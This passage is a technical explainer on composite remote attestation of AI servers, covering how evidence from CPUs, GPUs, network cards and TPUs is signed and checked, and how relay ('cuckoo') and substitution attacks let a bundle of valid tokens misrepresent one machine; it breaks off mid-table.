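# Composite attestation of AI servers: how to bind the evidence from CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and network cards

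## Remote attestation and servers with many attesting parts

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of its identity and state. The distant party cannot physically inspect the machine and often has no reason to trust the people who can, so it relies on a chip inside the machine that holds a secret key and signs statements about the firmware and software running there. A bank might require such a statement before it lets another system connect to its own, or a company might require one before it sends a secret to a rented computer.

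Remote attestation is harder on AI servers because they have many parts that sign separately. The main processor (CPU), the GPUs that do most of the arithmetic, the network cards and a small security chip on the motherboard can each sign a statement, but each statement covers only the part that signed it. Composite attestation combines these statements so that the remote party learns about one whole machine. TPUs, Google's AI accelerators, raise the same problem when they sit beside a CPU and sign their own statements.

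### One challenge to one chip

The simplest case involves a single chip and a verifier, the party or service that checks evidence against trusted keys and expected values. Before the chip ships, its manufacturer gives it a key pair. The private key *sk* stays inside the chip. The manufacturer certifies the public key *pk*, usually through one or two intermediate certificates, so a chain of signatures links *pk* to a root certificate that the manufacturer publishes.

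Each time the chip starts, code in read-only memory computes a cryptographic hash of the firmware before handing control to it. The hash is a short value that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes, and nobody can feasibly construct different firmware with the same hash. Engineers call the recorded hash a measurement, written *m*. This order matters because altered firmware could record any value if it measured itself.

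The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce *n*, a fresh random value, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip computes the signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ joins two strings end to end, and returns *n*, *m*, σ and its certificates.
3. The verifier follows the certificates from *pk* up to a root it already holds, checks σ with *pk*, compares *n* with the value it sent, and looks for *m* in its list of expected values.
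4. The verifier signs a result, in the simplest case "pass" or "fail", for whoever has to act on it.

Omitting any one of these checks makes fraud easy. Without the certificates, anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop and sign the right measurement with it. Without the nonce, an operator can record a good answer, install altered firmware and replay the answer. Without the expected value, the verifier can't tell whether the reported firmware is a version that anyone has examined. Even a match shows only that the chip started a particular version of the firmware, which may contain bugs that the examination missed.

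A matching nonce shows only that the chip signed after the verifier issued the challenge, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The measurement may date from boot, weeks earlier, and the chip's state can change a moment after it signs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the document in January 2023 as RFC 9334, and the later standards build on its vocabulary.

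### Roles and message flow

In that vocabulary, the chip is the attester, and the data it signs is evidence. Birkholz and colleagues divide even a single attester into an attesting environment, which measures and signs, and a target environment, which is measured. In the exchange above, the read-only code and the signing key belong to the attesting environment, and the firmware is the target environment.

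The relying party is the party that acts on the outcome of attestation. It might be separate from the verifier, such as a service that holds a decryption key. Evidence comes in each vendor's own format, and checking it requires the vendors' root certificates and expected values. The verifier's signed conclusion, called the attestation result, can have one format for all vendors, and the relying party needs only one trusted key to check it. The relying party therefore leaves the appraisal of evidence to the verifier and applies its own policy to the result.

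An attester can deliver its evidence in two ways. In the passport model, it sends the evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to any relying party. In the background-check model, it gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for the result. A server with thousands of users would probably do better with the passport model, since one appraisal serves them all, though the result each user gets is minutes or hours old. A service about to release a valuable key has more reason to request a fresh appraisal through the background-check model.

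The verifier also relies on an endorser, typically the manufacturer, to vouch for the chip's key and for the chip's ability to measure and sign properly, and on a reference value provider, often the same company, to supply the expected values. A manufacturer's endorsement usually covers every device of a given model, which can be too broad. Birkholz and colleagues describe an enterprise that wants only its own laptops on its network. Proof that a laptop is genuine and healthy doesn't show that the enterprise owns it. Similarly, a verifier checking a server needs to know whether a genuine, healthy GPU is one of that server's GPUs.

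### Composite devices

Section 3.3 of RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) covers machines that contain several attesters. It calls such a machine a composite device, whose trustworthiness can be judged only by appraising all of its sub-entities. Its example is a large network router, a chassis with several slots. Each slot measures its own boot process and generates its own evidence, but only the main slot can communicate with the verifier. The main slot therefore acts as lead attester: it collects evidence from the other slots (the sub-attesters), adds evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends everything to the verifier. The same pattern applies to a group of routers, where one router acts as lead attester for the rest.

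The lead attester cannot reliably measure every part itself, according to a draft from the IETF (2026). PCIe, the bus that connects GPUs and network cards to the CPU, does not give the CPU direct electrical access to a part's memory. It works more like a network, and changeable firmware in the part can stand between the CPU and the data it is trying to read. If an attacker has altered that firmware, it can return the data that the lead attester expects. Each part therefore needs its own attesting environment and signing key, an arrangement that the draft calls Class 1.

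RFC 9334 leaves open how the lead attester handles the sub-attesters' evidence. It may pass the evidence on unchanged, use it to make a statement of its own, or act as a verifier inside the machine and send out only its conclusions. These options require very different amounts of trust. The outside verifier can check the GPU's own signature if it arrives intact, but has to rely on the lead attester's appraisal of the GPU if it receives only a conclusion. The same IETF draft, which is still a work in progress, is meant to clarify and extend the definition by sorting composite attesters into classes.

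### EAT, SPDM and confidential VMs

Three pieces of existing technology recur in nearly every scheme for AI servers.

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a format for attestation claims. The IETF published it in April 2025 as RFC 9711. An EAT is a protected, normally signed, set of named claims, such as a nonce, a permanent device identifier, a manufacturer and a software version. It can carry either evidence or results. For a composite device, an EAT can contain a submodule for each part. A part without its own key appears as a plain set of claims under the surrounding token's signature. A part with its own key can appear as a complete signed token nested inside the larger one. Alternatively, the larger token can hold only a hash of the part's claims, with the claims sent separately. Unlike sending two tokens side by side, nesting ties the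 inner token to the outer one.

SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, works closer to the hardware. The *SPDM Specification* from DMTF, an industry association for systems management, defines messages between two endpoints. A requester uses them to authenticate a responder, get its measurements, and agree on keys for an encrypted session. Version 1.4.0 dates from May 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made the specifications an international standard in February 2026. The requester is usually in the same server as the device, for instance in a management controller. SPDM therefore gets signed measurements out of a GPU, but another mechanism has to carry them to a remote verifier.

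Cloud providers normally divide a physical server into virtual machines controlled by host software, which can read everything inside them. A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

The host still has considerable power over the VM. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao), part of the Linux kernel's documentation, lists the powers that remain. The host creates and destroys the VM, and can starve it of processor time or bandwidth. It also loads the VM's initial firmware and kernel, so nobody should trust those images until attestation has confirmed them. The most awkward power for AI servers is the host's control over the VM's communication with most of the hardware. When software in the VM opens what looks like a GPU, the host can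 strongly influence what that software actually reaches. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Fossati, Poirier and Birkholz, 2026) concludes that a device assigned by the host must supply evidence of its identity, firmware and configuration before the VM can trust it.

### Who wants evidence about the whole server

Owners of model weights have an interest in attestation because anyone who copies the weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, has the model. RFC 9334 describes a small version of their problem, in which a manufacturer sells devices that contain an encrypted machine-learning model and releases the decryption key only after a device passes attestation. A developer that runs its model on somebody else's servers has much the same problem, but must guard against the data-centre operator. While the model runs, its weights sit largely in GPU memory, and in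 a cluster some of the model's data also crosses the network cards, so evidence about the CPU alone would not cover the hardware that matters most.

Users who send private prompts want the same assurance for their own data. A hospital submitting patient records or a company submitting source code would like to know beforehand that the operator cannot read them. Birkholz and colleagues extend the model-protection case to any confidential data. The extension fits prompts well because they pass through the same chips as the weights.

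A third group wants to check claims about AI computing from outside. A regulator or another party to an international agreement might want to know whether a server runs only the model its owner declared, or whether it only runs finished models and never trains new ones. They care less about secrecy than about having a complete account of the hardware. A weight owner can ignore an extra GPU that never receives the weights, but an inspector measuring how much computing a server can do has to know about it. The party being inspected also has physical control of the hardware. Even good evidence from one server can't show whether there are other, undeclared servers.

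### An example server and the claim about it

The running example is a server with one confidential VM, eight GPUs, two network cards and a platform root of trust, which is a small security chip that measures the server's own firmware.

| Part | Number | Job in the example | Who vouches for its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM | 1 | Receives prompts and weights, runs the model-serving software | CPU maker |
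| GPU | 8 | Holds weights, does the arithmetic | GPU maker |
| Network card | 2 | Carries traffic to users and other servers | Card maker |
| Platform root of trust | 1 | Measures platform firmware, handles no workload data | Server maker or operator |

That makes twelve parts and twelve signing keys, though strictly the key that signs for the VM belongs to the processor beneath it. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), an early draft from September by engineers at Microsoft and NVIDIA, describes current practice with such machines. If a verifier can get per-device evidence at all, it has to run a separate transaction for each device and reconstruct the platform from the independently signed responses. No signed document ties together one nonce, the state of the root of trust and the set of device evidence. The draft proposes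 making the platform root of trust the lead attester and the peripherals its sub-attesters. The confidential VM is the other natural candidate for lead attester because it runs the customer's software, but the draft leaves attestation on the customer's side out of scope.

Probably no single company can vouch for all twelve parts of the example server, a difficulty that the last column of the table hides. In *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a talk at the FOSDEM developers' conference, Deshpande pointed out that even the confidential VM is two attesters with separate supply chains, since the workload comes from its owner and the platform underneath comes from a company such as Intel or Arm. A GPU adds another supplier and possibly another verifier. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, a further draft by Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues (2026),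 covers how several verifiers might divide the work. The GPU maker certifies a GPU's key at the factory, before the GPU is installed in a chassis, so the certificate cannot name the machine the GPU ends up in.

The verifier wants to establish that these twelve parts form one machine, that each of them is in a known state, and that the workload's unencrypted data goes only to them. Encrypted data is exempt because the server has to send encrypted answers out through its network cards.

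The single-chip exchange can establish only the middle clause. Twelve successful exchanges show that each of twelve parts, taken alone, is genuine and in a known state. However carefully the verifier checks each part, these results don't show that the parts form one machine, because a GPU in another building can pass the same check as the GPU in the chassis. They also don't show where the data goes. That depends on the connections between the parts, many of which the untrusted host sets up.

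## What the evidence from each component proves

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Google each decided separately what their chips would sign, so "in a known state" means something different for each component. The evidence for a confidential VM covers the software that started inside it. The evidence from an NVIDIA GPU covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver that operates it. For TPUs, Google's public documents describe no signed evidence that an outsider could check.

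### The CPU: Intel's TDX quote

Intel calls the signed evidence for a TDX virtual machine a quote. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, describes tests of attestation on Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It lists the fields that a verifier most needs to check. The testers tried to work out the expected values of several of these fields independently.

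| Field | Contents | Could CENSUS reproduce the value? |
|---|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates confidential VMs from the host | No |
| MRTD | Hash of the VM's initial memory, normally its virtual firmware | Yes, with a tool from Google |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Measurements that accumulate during boot and afterwards | RTMR1 exactly; RTMR0 not attempted |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes of the VM software's own choosing | Not applicable |

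MRTD gets its value before the VM runs and never changes. An RTMR (runtime measurement register) starts at zero and grows. Each time the boot software loads something, it extends a register:

RTMR_new = H(RTMR_old ‖ H(item))

H is a hash function. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a chosen value or remove an entry, so the final value depends on every item and on their order. A verifier therefore needs the whole sequence. It can compute the expected final value in advance, or take a log of the items from the VM, repeat the hashing and check whether the result matches the register's final value.

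CENSUS tried the first method with an Ubuntu image that packed the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel command line into one file. The predicted RTMR1 matched the value in the quote. RTMR2 stayed at zero, which is correct for an image that boots without a separate bootloader such as GRUB. A verifier can't reuse expected values from an image that boots differently, even if both contain the same kernel.

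MRSEAM, the hash of the TDX module, is harder to interpret. At the time of the tests, Intel offered no way for outsiders to rebuild the module from source and get the same hash, so a match showed only that the machine ran a version on somebody's list of good versions. The quote also has a field that identifies the module's signer. CENSUS found this field empty, which Intel told the testers to expect when Intel itself is the signer.

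REPORTDATA differs from the other fields because software in the VM fills it. The processor signs the 64 bytes without checking what they mean. A 32-byte nonce leaves room for a 32-byte hash of something else, such as a public key or another device's evidence, and most schemes for combining evidence depend on this spare space. The signed field proves only that software inside a VM with the measurements in the quote supplied those bytes. The verifier can believe the contents if the measurements match software that fills the field correctly, but the contents prove very little if an unmeasured program could also have filled it.

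### From local report to signed quote

A TDX virtual machine cannot produce a quote alone. The signing happens outside it, in several steps.

1. Software in the VM supplies the 64 bytes and requests a report. The processor generates the report with an instruction called SEAMREPORT and inserts the measurements itself. Only the same physical machine can check this report.
2. The report goes to the TD Quoting Enclave, a small program that Intel signs and the cloud provider runs in isolated memory outside the VM.
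3. The enclave derives an attestation key from a secret in the processor's fuses. Each processor has a different secret, and it never leaves the chip.
4. A second key, the Platform Certification Key, signs the attestation key. It is specific to the processor, and Intel issues its certificate.
5. The enclave converts the report into a quote, signs the quote with the attestation key and returns it with the certificates.

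The verifier follows the signatures from the quote to the attestation key that signed it, then to the Platform Certification Key that signed the attestation key, and then through two further certificates to Intel's root. It also gets lists of revoked certificates from Intel, and data on which versions of the processor's security firmware are out of date. It should check the debug setting too, since a VM in debug mode gives the host access that a confidential VM is meant to deny.

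All of this depends on trusting Intel. CENSUS points out that Intel could use the Platform Certification Key to certify another attestation key, and the certificates would still verify. It advises customers to check the measurements and the nonce themselves rather than rely only on the verdict of Intel's verification service. This is sensible protection against a service that makes mistakes or applies a loose policy, but it would not help much if Intel were dishonest, because Intel could forge a quote containing all the right measurements.

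If every check passes, the verifier can conclude that a genuine Intel processor, with security firmware at a known level, is running a VM that started from known firmware and a known kernel. It can also conclude that software in the VM had seen the nonce. The quote has no standard field for the GPUs or network cards attached to the machine. It could be identical whether the machine has eight genuine GPUs, none, or software imitating them, unless a program in the VM examined the devices and recorded something in REPORTDATA or an RTMR.

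### AMD's equivalent

On AMD processors with SEV-SNP, the VM's report is signed directly by the AMD Secure Processor, a separate security processor on the same chip package, without a quoting enclave. The report contains a hash of the VM's initial memory and a 64-byte field for the VM's own data, which serves the same purpose as REPORTDATA. The report has no counterpart to the RTMRs, so anything that loads after launch has to be measured another way.

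According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the report from the AMD Secure Processor covers the hardware and firmware environment. Evidence about the bootloader and kernel comes from a virtual TPM that Google manages, which is software that imitates the security chip found on many motherboards. A customer who trusts AMD but not Google therefore has good evidence about the hardware and firmware, but has to trust Google about the kernel. If the cloud provider permits it, the customer can avoid this problem by putting a hash of the kernel into the VM's initial memory, so that AMD's signature covers it.

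### The GPU: NVIDIA's keys and certificates

NVIDIA's published overviews of its confidential-computing GPUs leave out much of the detail. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and other researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, is the fullest public account. They reconstructed it by adding logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers, intercepting calls in its attestation software and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Their test machine had eight H100 GPUs, but their system did not yet support passing more than one at a time to a confidential VM.

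It is still unclear which of the GPU's internal security processors handles attestation. An NVIDIA talk assigned it to one, while the patents assign it to another, called SEC2. Gu and colleagues regard the question as unimportant for security because both processors are inside the GPU's trusted boundary. That seems right for a remote verifier, who has to trust the whole chip either way.

The GPU uses two keys for attestation. NVIDIA burns the Device Identity Key, which is unique to each GPU and never changes, into the fuses during manufacturing. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive the attestation key, which signs the reports. If that firmware is altered, its measurements change and the GPU derives a different attestation key, so the altered firmware can't sign with the good version's key.

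Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

- the attestation certificate, which contains the public attestation key and carries a signature from the Device Identity Key;
- the device identity certificate, which NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs for that one GPU;
- the provisioner certificate;
- the model certificate;
- NVIDIA's root certificate, which signs itself.

The verifier fetches the first two from the GPU and the rest from the NVIDIA driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root and matching false certificates beneath it, so the verifier replaces the root it receives with its own copy. It then checks each signature and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

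### The GPU's attestation report

Once the certificates pass, the verifier requests the report. The report has 64 measurement records. Each record contains a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a few bytes that describe its format and size. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.

Gu and colleagues describe how the verifier checks the hashes. The verifier uses the two version identifiers to download two reference integrity manifests from NVIDIA. Each manifest is a signed file of expected measurements with its own certificate chain, which the verifier checks against a second root it already holds. The verifier combines the expected values into one list and compares each record in the report with the values allowed for it. If any record does not match, the verifier concludes that the GPU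 is not in the expected state.

A match on every record shows that an NVIDIA GPU with an unrevoked identity has loaded firmware that NVIDIA lists as good. It does not show that anyone outside NVIDIA has examined the firmware, most of which is closed. Gu and colleagues scanned the GPU's control registers from the host, reading the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing switched on, 99.78 per cent of the positions returned zero, which suggests that the GPU's firewall hides nearly everything. But 1,042 positions still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of its registers do. A verifier can't tell from a matching hash whether those positions are harmless.

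Verification can take place inside the confidential VM, as in the procedure above, or at NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token in the EAT format. This token is an attestation result, although people often call it the GPU's token.

The attestation report also omits one setting that affects whether the GPU will accept work. In CENSUS's tests, software in the VM had to switch the GPU to a "ready" state after each reboot before the GPU could run anything. This is a useful safeguard because the software can refuse to make the switch until the GPU has passed its checks, but a remote verifier has to trust that the software did so.

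A GPU's attestation report does not identify the VM, the CPU or the other GPUs that share the server. In the attack model of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a hostile host can detach a GPU, reattach it, or reassign it from one confidential VM to another. A GPU could sign a valid report before such a move, and the report would not show where the GPU went.

### The driver missing from the GPU's report

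The driver is the software in the VM's kernel that operates the GPU. NVIDIA distributes some of the GPU's firmware with the driver, which loads it from the VM's disk. The GPU measures that firmware when it arrives, and also measures the VBIOS and the fuses. CENSUS found that the report doesn't cover the driver itself.

The GPU's measurements cover what the GPU runs, so they don't show whether the driver has been modified. This is easy to miss because the report contains a driver version, which the verifier uses to download the right manifest. An attacker could modify the driver but leave the firmware file unchanged and load it normally, and all 64 records would still match.

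A modified driver is dangerous because the driver holds one end of the encrypted session between the VM and the GPU. In the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, the driver and the GPU agree on a master secret, and every key that protects data between them comes from it. A malicious driver could pass those keys to the host, and the operator could then read the prompts and weights in transit even though the GPU's evidence remained accurate.

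The evidence about the driver therefore has to come from the CPU side. CENSUS suggests two Linux features. The Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes files as the kernel loads them and records the hashes. dm-verity checks each block of a disk against a tree of hashes. If the top hash of the tree is on the kernel's command line, and the boot process measures the command line, one register value in the quote fixes the contents of the whole disk, including the driver.

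A designer has to check that one of these is in place. In CENSUS's test setup, a script installed the drivers when the VM first booted, after the firmware and kernel image had been measured. A verifier that compared only those early measurements with their expected values would accept the VM no matter which driver the script had installed. The simplest remedy is probably to build the driver into a read-only image covered by dm-verity, though every driver update would then require a new image and new expected values.

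### Network cards and DPUs

A network card with its own processor cores and operating system is often called a data processing unit (DPU). Both DPUs and simpler network cards can provide evidence through SPDM, a protocol for retrieving signed measurements from a device. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, for example, supports SPDM.

In an SPDM exchange, the requester first gets the card's certificate chain, then asks for measurements, sending a 32-byte nonce with the request. The card returns measurement blocks, each with an index number and a type such as unchangeable start-up code, updatable firmware or hardware configuration. If the requester asks for a signature, the card signs the exchange, including the nonce, with the private key that matches its certificate. Without a signature, anybody between the requester and the card could have altered the measurements.

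Freshness is harder to prove than with a CPU quote because the requester is usually inside the same server. If the server's management controller chooses the nonce, an operator who controls that device could save the exchange and present it to a remote verifier later. To prevent this, the controller has to use the remote verifier's nonce or a value computed from it. It also has to forward the messages that the signature covers, because the verifier can't check the signature without them.

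SPDM defines the format of the measurements, but the manufacturer decides most of what they mean. With a DPU, the verifier has to find out whether the measurements cover the operating system on the card's own cores or only the firmware beneath it. The server's owner can usually install that operating system, which may handle all the traffic through the card. A card can prove which firmware it runs without proving which server it is in, which VM uses it or what is at the other end of the cable.

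How much a network card's evidence matters depends on whether the card handles unencrypted data. Gu and colleagues distinguish GPUs from ordinary input and output devices. A network card or a disk only has to deliver data, so software in the confidential VM can encrypt the data first, and the device can stay untrusted. A GPU has to compute on the data and needs it unencrypted in its memory. If a card in the example server carries only encrypted traffic, altered firmware on it could reveal only the amount and timing of that traffic. If the operator moves encryption onto a DPU to save CPU time, or lets the card read GPU memory directly, the card receives unencrypted data and its evidence matters as much as the GPU's.

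### TPUs

Google has used attestation with TPUs for some time, but it checks the evidence itself. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) is the main description, and covers a service that uses Gemini models to process private data from phones. The service's ordinary servers use confidential VMs on AMD processors. The models run on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, whose root of trust is Titan, Google's own security chip.

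Attestation on this platform covers the software from the first changeable code up to the operating system, and depends on keys that Google ties to the Titan chip at the factory. Google's systems compare the evidence with internal reference values. If it matches, they give the server a secret key. A user's phone will communicate only with servers that can show they control such a key. Google describes this attestation as "internal-facing", and the phone never receives signed evidence about the TPU or its host.

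Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. The public summary, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), describes how a central Google system called Borg Prime, which also schedules work across Google's network, checks the attestation evidence and issues signed tokens to the servers that pass. Servers then accept one another based on these tokens, so they rely on Borg Prime's checks. The tokens expire, so their freshness depends partly on accurate clocks, which Google maintains with a protected time service.

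Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects strongly against a rogue administrator but not against Google acting as a whole. For example, Google could make Borg Prime issue tokens to a modified server that copied user data elsewhere. They consider this unavoidable, because practical AI inference needs unencrypted data and whoever designs the hardware could always add a way to extract it.

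The point about hardware designers applies equally to NVIDIA and Intel, but in practice Google's own TPUs are a different case. When Google rents out an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA makes the chip and Google has physical control of it, so a dishonest operator would also need a flaw in the chip or NVIDIA's help. With a TPU in Google's own data centre, Google designs the chip, operates the building and checks the evidence. Google publishes hashes of the service's application software in a public ledger, and in November 2025 it said that later releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. The ledger makes it harder to change the software quietly, but a published hash is not evidence that a particular machine is running that software.

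The newer TPU 8tx may change this position. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced it and the 8i Max on 9 November. The 8tx uses AMD host processors, and AMD describes it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). According to AMD, the system checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory (TechRadar, *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*).

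An outside verifier currently has no TPU-signed evidence to work with. Something in the server presumably has to receive evidence from the TPU to check its identity, but that check happens inside the server. A remote party needs either the TPU's evidence itself or signed evidence about the software that examined it. Google has published no certificate chain, report format or list of expected measurements for either purpose, and TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* states that customers can't attach TPUs to Confidential VMs, a restriction that was still there a week after the announcement.

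The gap will matter more if TPUs are installed outside Google's data centres, and TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own. A model developer that sent its weights to such a site would have to worry about the site's operator as well as Google. It could rely on Google's internal checks only as far as it trusted Google to run them properly on a machine that somebody else controls.

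The table sets out the evidence for each component, including what it contains about neighbouring parts.

| Component | Signer | Freshness | Information about neighbouring parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM on Intel TDX | Intel's quoting enclave, with a key specific to the processor | Remote verifier's nonce in REPORTDATA; the measurements date from launch, boot or later extensions | None, unless software in the VM adds it to REPORTDATA or an RTMR |
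| Confidential VM on AMD SEV-SNP | AMD Secure Processor | Remote verifier's nonce in the 64-byte field; the measurement dates from launch | None, unless software in the VM adds it to the 64-byte field |
| NVIDIA GPU | The GPU, with an attestation key that depends on its firmware | Nonce from whoever requests the report, often software in the VM | A driver version, but no measurement of the driver; nothing about the CPU, the VM or other GPUs |
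| Network card or DPU | The card, through SPDM | Nonce from the requester, usually inside the same server | Normally none |
| TPU and its host | Keys tied to Titan for the host, within Google; no published TPU signature | Google's internal tokens expire; outsiders cannot send a challenge to the TPU | AMD states that the 8tx system checks each TPU, but outsiders get no evidence of the check |

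## Why a bundle of valid tokens does not prove one machine

A GPU's signed report contains nothing about the server around it, and a CPU's quote normally contains nothing about the GPUs. Giving both chips the same fresh nonce does not prove that they are in the same server, because the operator passes the nonce to the chips and can choose chips in different servers.

### A counterexample with two buildings

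Suppose an operator has a server in building A. Its CPU is genuine and runs a confidential VM with the expected software. The server's GPU has confidential computing switched off, so the operator can read its memory. In building B, the operator has another GPU that is genuine, runs approved firmware and has confidential computing switched on. The operator also runs the collector, the untrusted software that fetches each component's evidence and assembles the bundle. The attestation exchange goes as follows.

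1. The verifier sends a nonce *n* and asks for a CPU token and a GPU token.
2. The collector gives *n* to the VM, which puts it in REPORTDATA and obtains a valid quote.
3. The collector sends *n* over the network to building B, where the good GPU signs a report containing it.
4. The collector returns the quote and the report together.

The verifier follows both certificate chains, checks both signatures, compares the measurements with the expected values and finds *n* in both tokens. Every check passes even though the CPU and the attested GPU are in different buildings, so passing the checks does not prove that the two chips form one machine.

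Stricter checks on the same two tokens would not help. If the operator moved the good GPU into the server in building A and repeated the exchange, the GPU would have the same key, firmware and certificates, so its report would have the same contents. Because the verifier would receive the same thing in both cases, it would have to accept both or reject both.

The distance between the buildings becomes harmful when the owner of the model weights sees a "pass" and releases the decryption key. The VM then decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPU beside it, where the operator can read them. That GPU still does the arithmetic correctly, so users notice nothing wrong.

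The same gap exists on the web. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) considers a client that checks both a service's TLS identity (the certificate behind a secure web connection) and its attestation evidence. Both can be valid and still belong to different endpoints. If the endpoint that receives the request can read it and forward it to the genuine service, the client gets the right answer, but its request is no longer confidential.

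Software inside the VM could defeat the two-building trick by authenticating the GPU itself before sending it any data. The protection would then depend on the software always making this check, which the verifier would have to establish from the VM's measurements because two tokens with the same nonce don't show it.

### The cuckoo attack

Parno's 2008 paper *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* named this kind of deception the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own. In the paper, Alice wants to know whether her PC is safe to use. The PC contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs measurements of the software the PC has loaded. Malware on the PC forwards Alice's challenge to the attacker's computer, which has its own TPM and has loaded good software. That TPM signs accurate measurements of the attacker's computer, but Alice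 thinks they describe her PC and types in her secrets.

The attack works because the manufacturer's certificate shows only that a key belongs to some genuine TPM. It does not identify the computer around the chip. Parno expressed the problem in predicate logic, and three of the rules are enough to show where it lies:

- On(*t*, *c*) ∧ PhysSecure(*c*) → TrustedT(*t*)
- On(*t*, *c*) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(*c*) → ¬TrustedT(*t*)
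- CompSaysOn(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*)

On(*t*, *c*) means that TPM *t* is in computer *c*, and CompSaysOn(*c*, *t*) means that *c* reports *t* as its own. A TPM is trustworthy if and only if its computer is physically secure, because TPMs have no guaranteed protection against someone who can open the case.

Alice's PC is physically secure and reports the attacker's TPM as its own. The rules then imply that the TPM is in her PC and is trustworthy. But the TPM is actually in the attacker's computer, which is not physically secure, so the rules also imply that it is untrustworthy. Parno traces the contradiction to the rule CompSaysOn → On, under which a TPM is in a computer if the computer reports that it is. A verifier applies the same rule to a server when it assumes that every GPU in the bundle is in the chassis.

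The GPU version is easier for the attacker in one respect, because the attacker can leave the GPU in building B intact and only needs it to answer the challenge. Parno's attacker has physical control of the remote TPM and can break into it, which also exposes any secrets that Alice encrypts with its key.

Parno considers two shortcuts and rejects both. Alice could cut her PC's network connection, but an attacker who has extracted the key from the remote TPM can give it to the malware in advance. She could also time the answer, since a distant chip should respond later. But TPMs then took half a second or more to sign, with considerable variation, and light can circle the Earth about four times in an average signing time. Timing looks no more promising for servers, because a kilometre between buildings adds only about ten microseconds to a round trip through optical fibre. The verifier would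 need to know the GPU's signing time more precisely than that.

The remaining solutions replace the faulty rule with a better source of information about where the chip is. One is a direct hardware channel to the chip that malware can't redirect. Another is a statement from a trusted person or organisation that this TPM is in this computer. Parno notes that a third party's certificate partly moves the problem to the third party, which must first find out which TPM is in which computer. For servers this is easier than it was for Alice, because a manufacturer can record the parts as it assembles the machine.

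*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes two checks that a verifier has to make: existence checking, which ordinary remote attestation does, and residence checking, which shows that the attesting chip is in a particular physical device. A bundle from the example server supports twelve existence checks but no residence checks.

Physical access to a device doesn't prove that the root of trust answering a request is inside it either. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) shows that even a cable plugged into the right device is not enough if malware controls the device, because any interface that doesn't connect directly to the root of trust passes through an untrusted component. In a server, the host sets up most of the connections between the CPU and the other parts, so a verifier can't assume that a request meant for the device in the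 next slot arrives there.

### Matching measurements as well as nonces

A verifier could require the two tokens to contain matching measurements as well as the same nonce. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) examines a scheme of this kind, intended to show that a confidential VM runs in a reputable cloud provider's data centre. The verifier requests a report from the VM and a signed statement from a TPM that the provider has certified. It then checks that both contain its nonce and that their boot measurements match.

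Rezabek and colleagues describe a "mix-and-match" attack on this scheme. The attacker starts the VM on a local machine and forwards every TPM request to an honest machine in the cloud. Forwarding gets the required matching nonce into both tokens. The attacker must also reproduce the same measurements on both machines, which is harder, but the measurements are hashes of software, and the same software should produce the same hashes on any compatible machine. So although matching measurements are good evidence that the software matches, they are weak evidence that both tokens came from the same machine.

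The proposed remedy for servers with an untrusted host uses a key specific to one machine's TPM. The VM puts a hash of the TPM's public attestation key into its own signed report, and the TPM releases the corresponding private key only if the host has started the expected software. The CPU's evidence then refers to a key that another machine's TPM cannot use.

The problem can also arise when one of the items is an ordinary certificate. *TEE Anchor* (2026) sets out to prevent an attack in which someone obtains a genuine attestation report from a machine within their physical reach and downloads a certificate chain published by a respected organisation. A verifier that checks the two items separately cannot detect that they come from different machines.

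### Five failures on the example server

A bundle of valid tokens can mislead in ways other than relay to another building. In the trust model Sun and colleagues use, the collector can drop, reorder or mislabel evidence but cannot forge a device's signature. The table applies this model to the example server.

| Failure | Example | Does a shared nonce stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A GPU in another server answers for GPU 3 | No, if the operator can relay the nonce |
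| Omission | The bundle leaves out GPU 8, which still receives weights | No |
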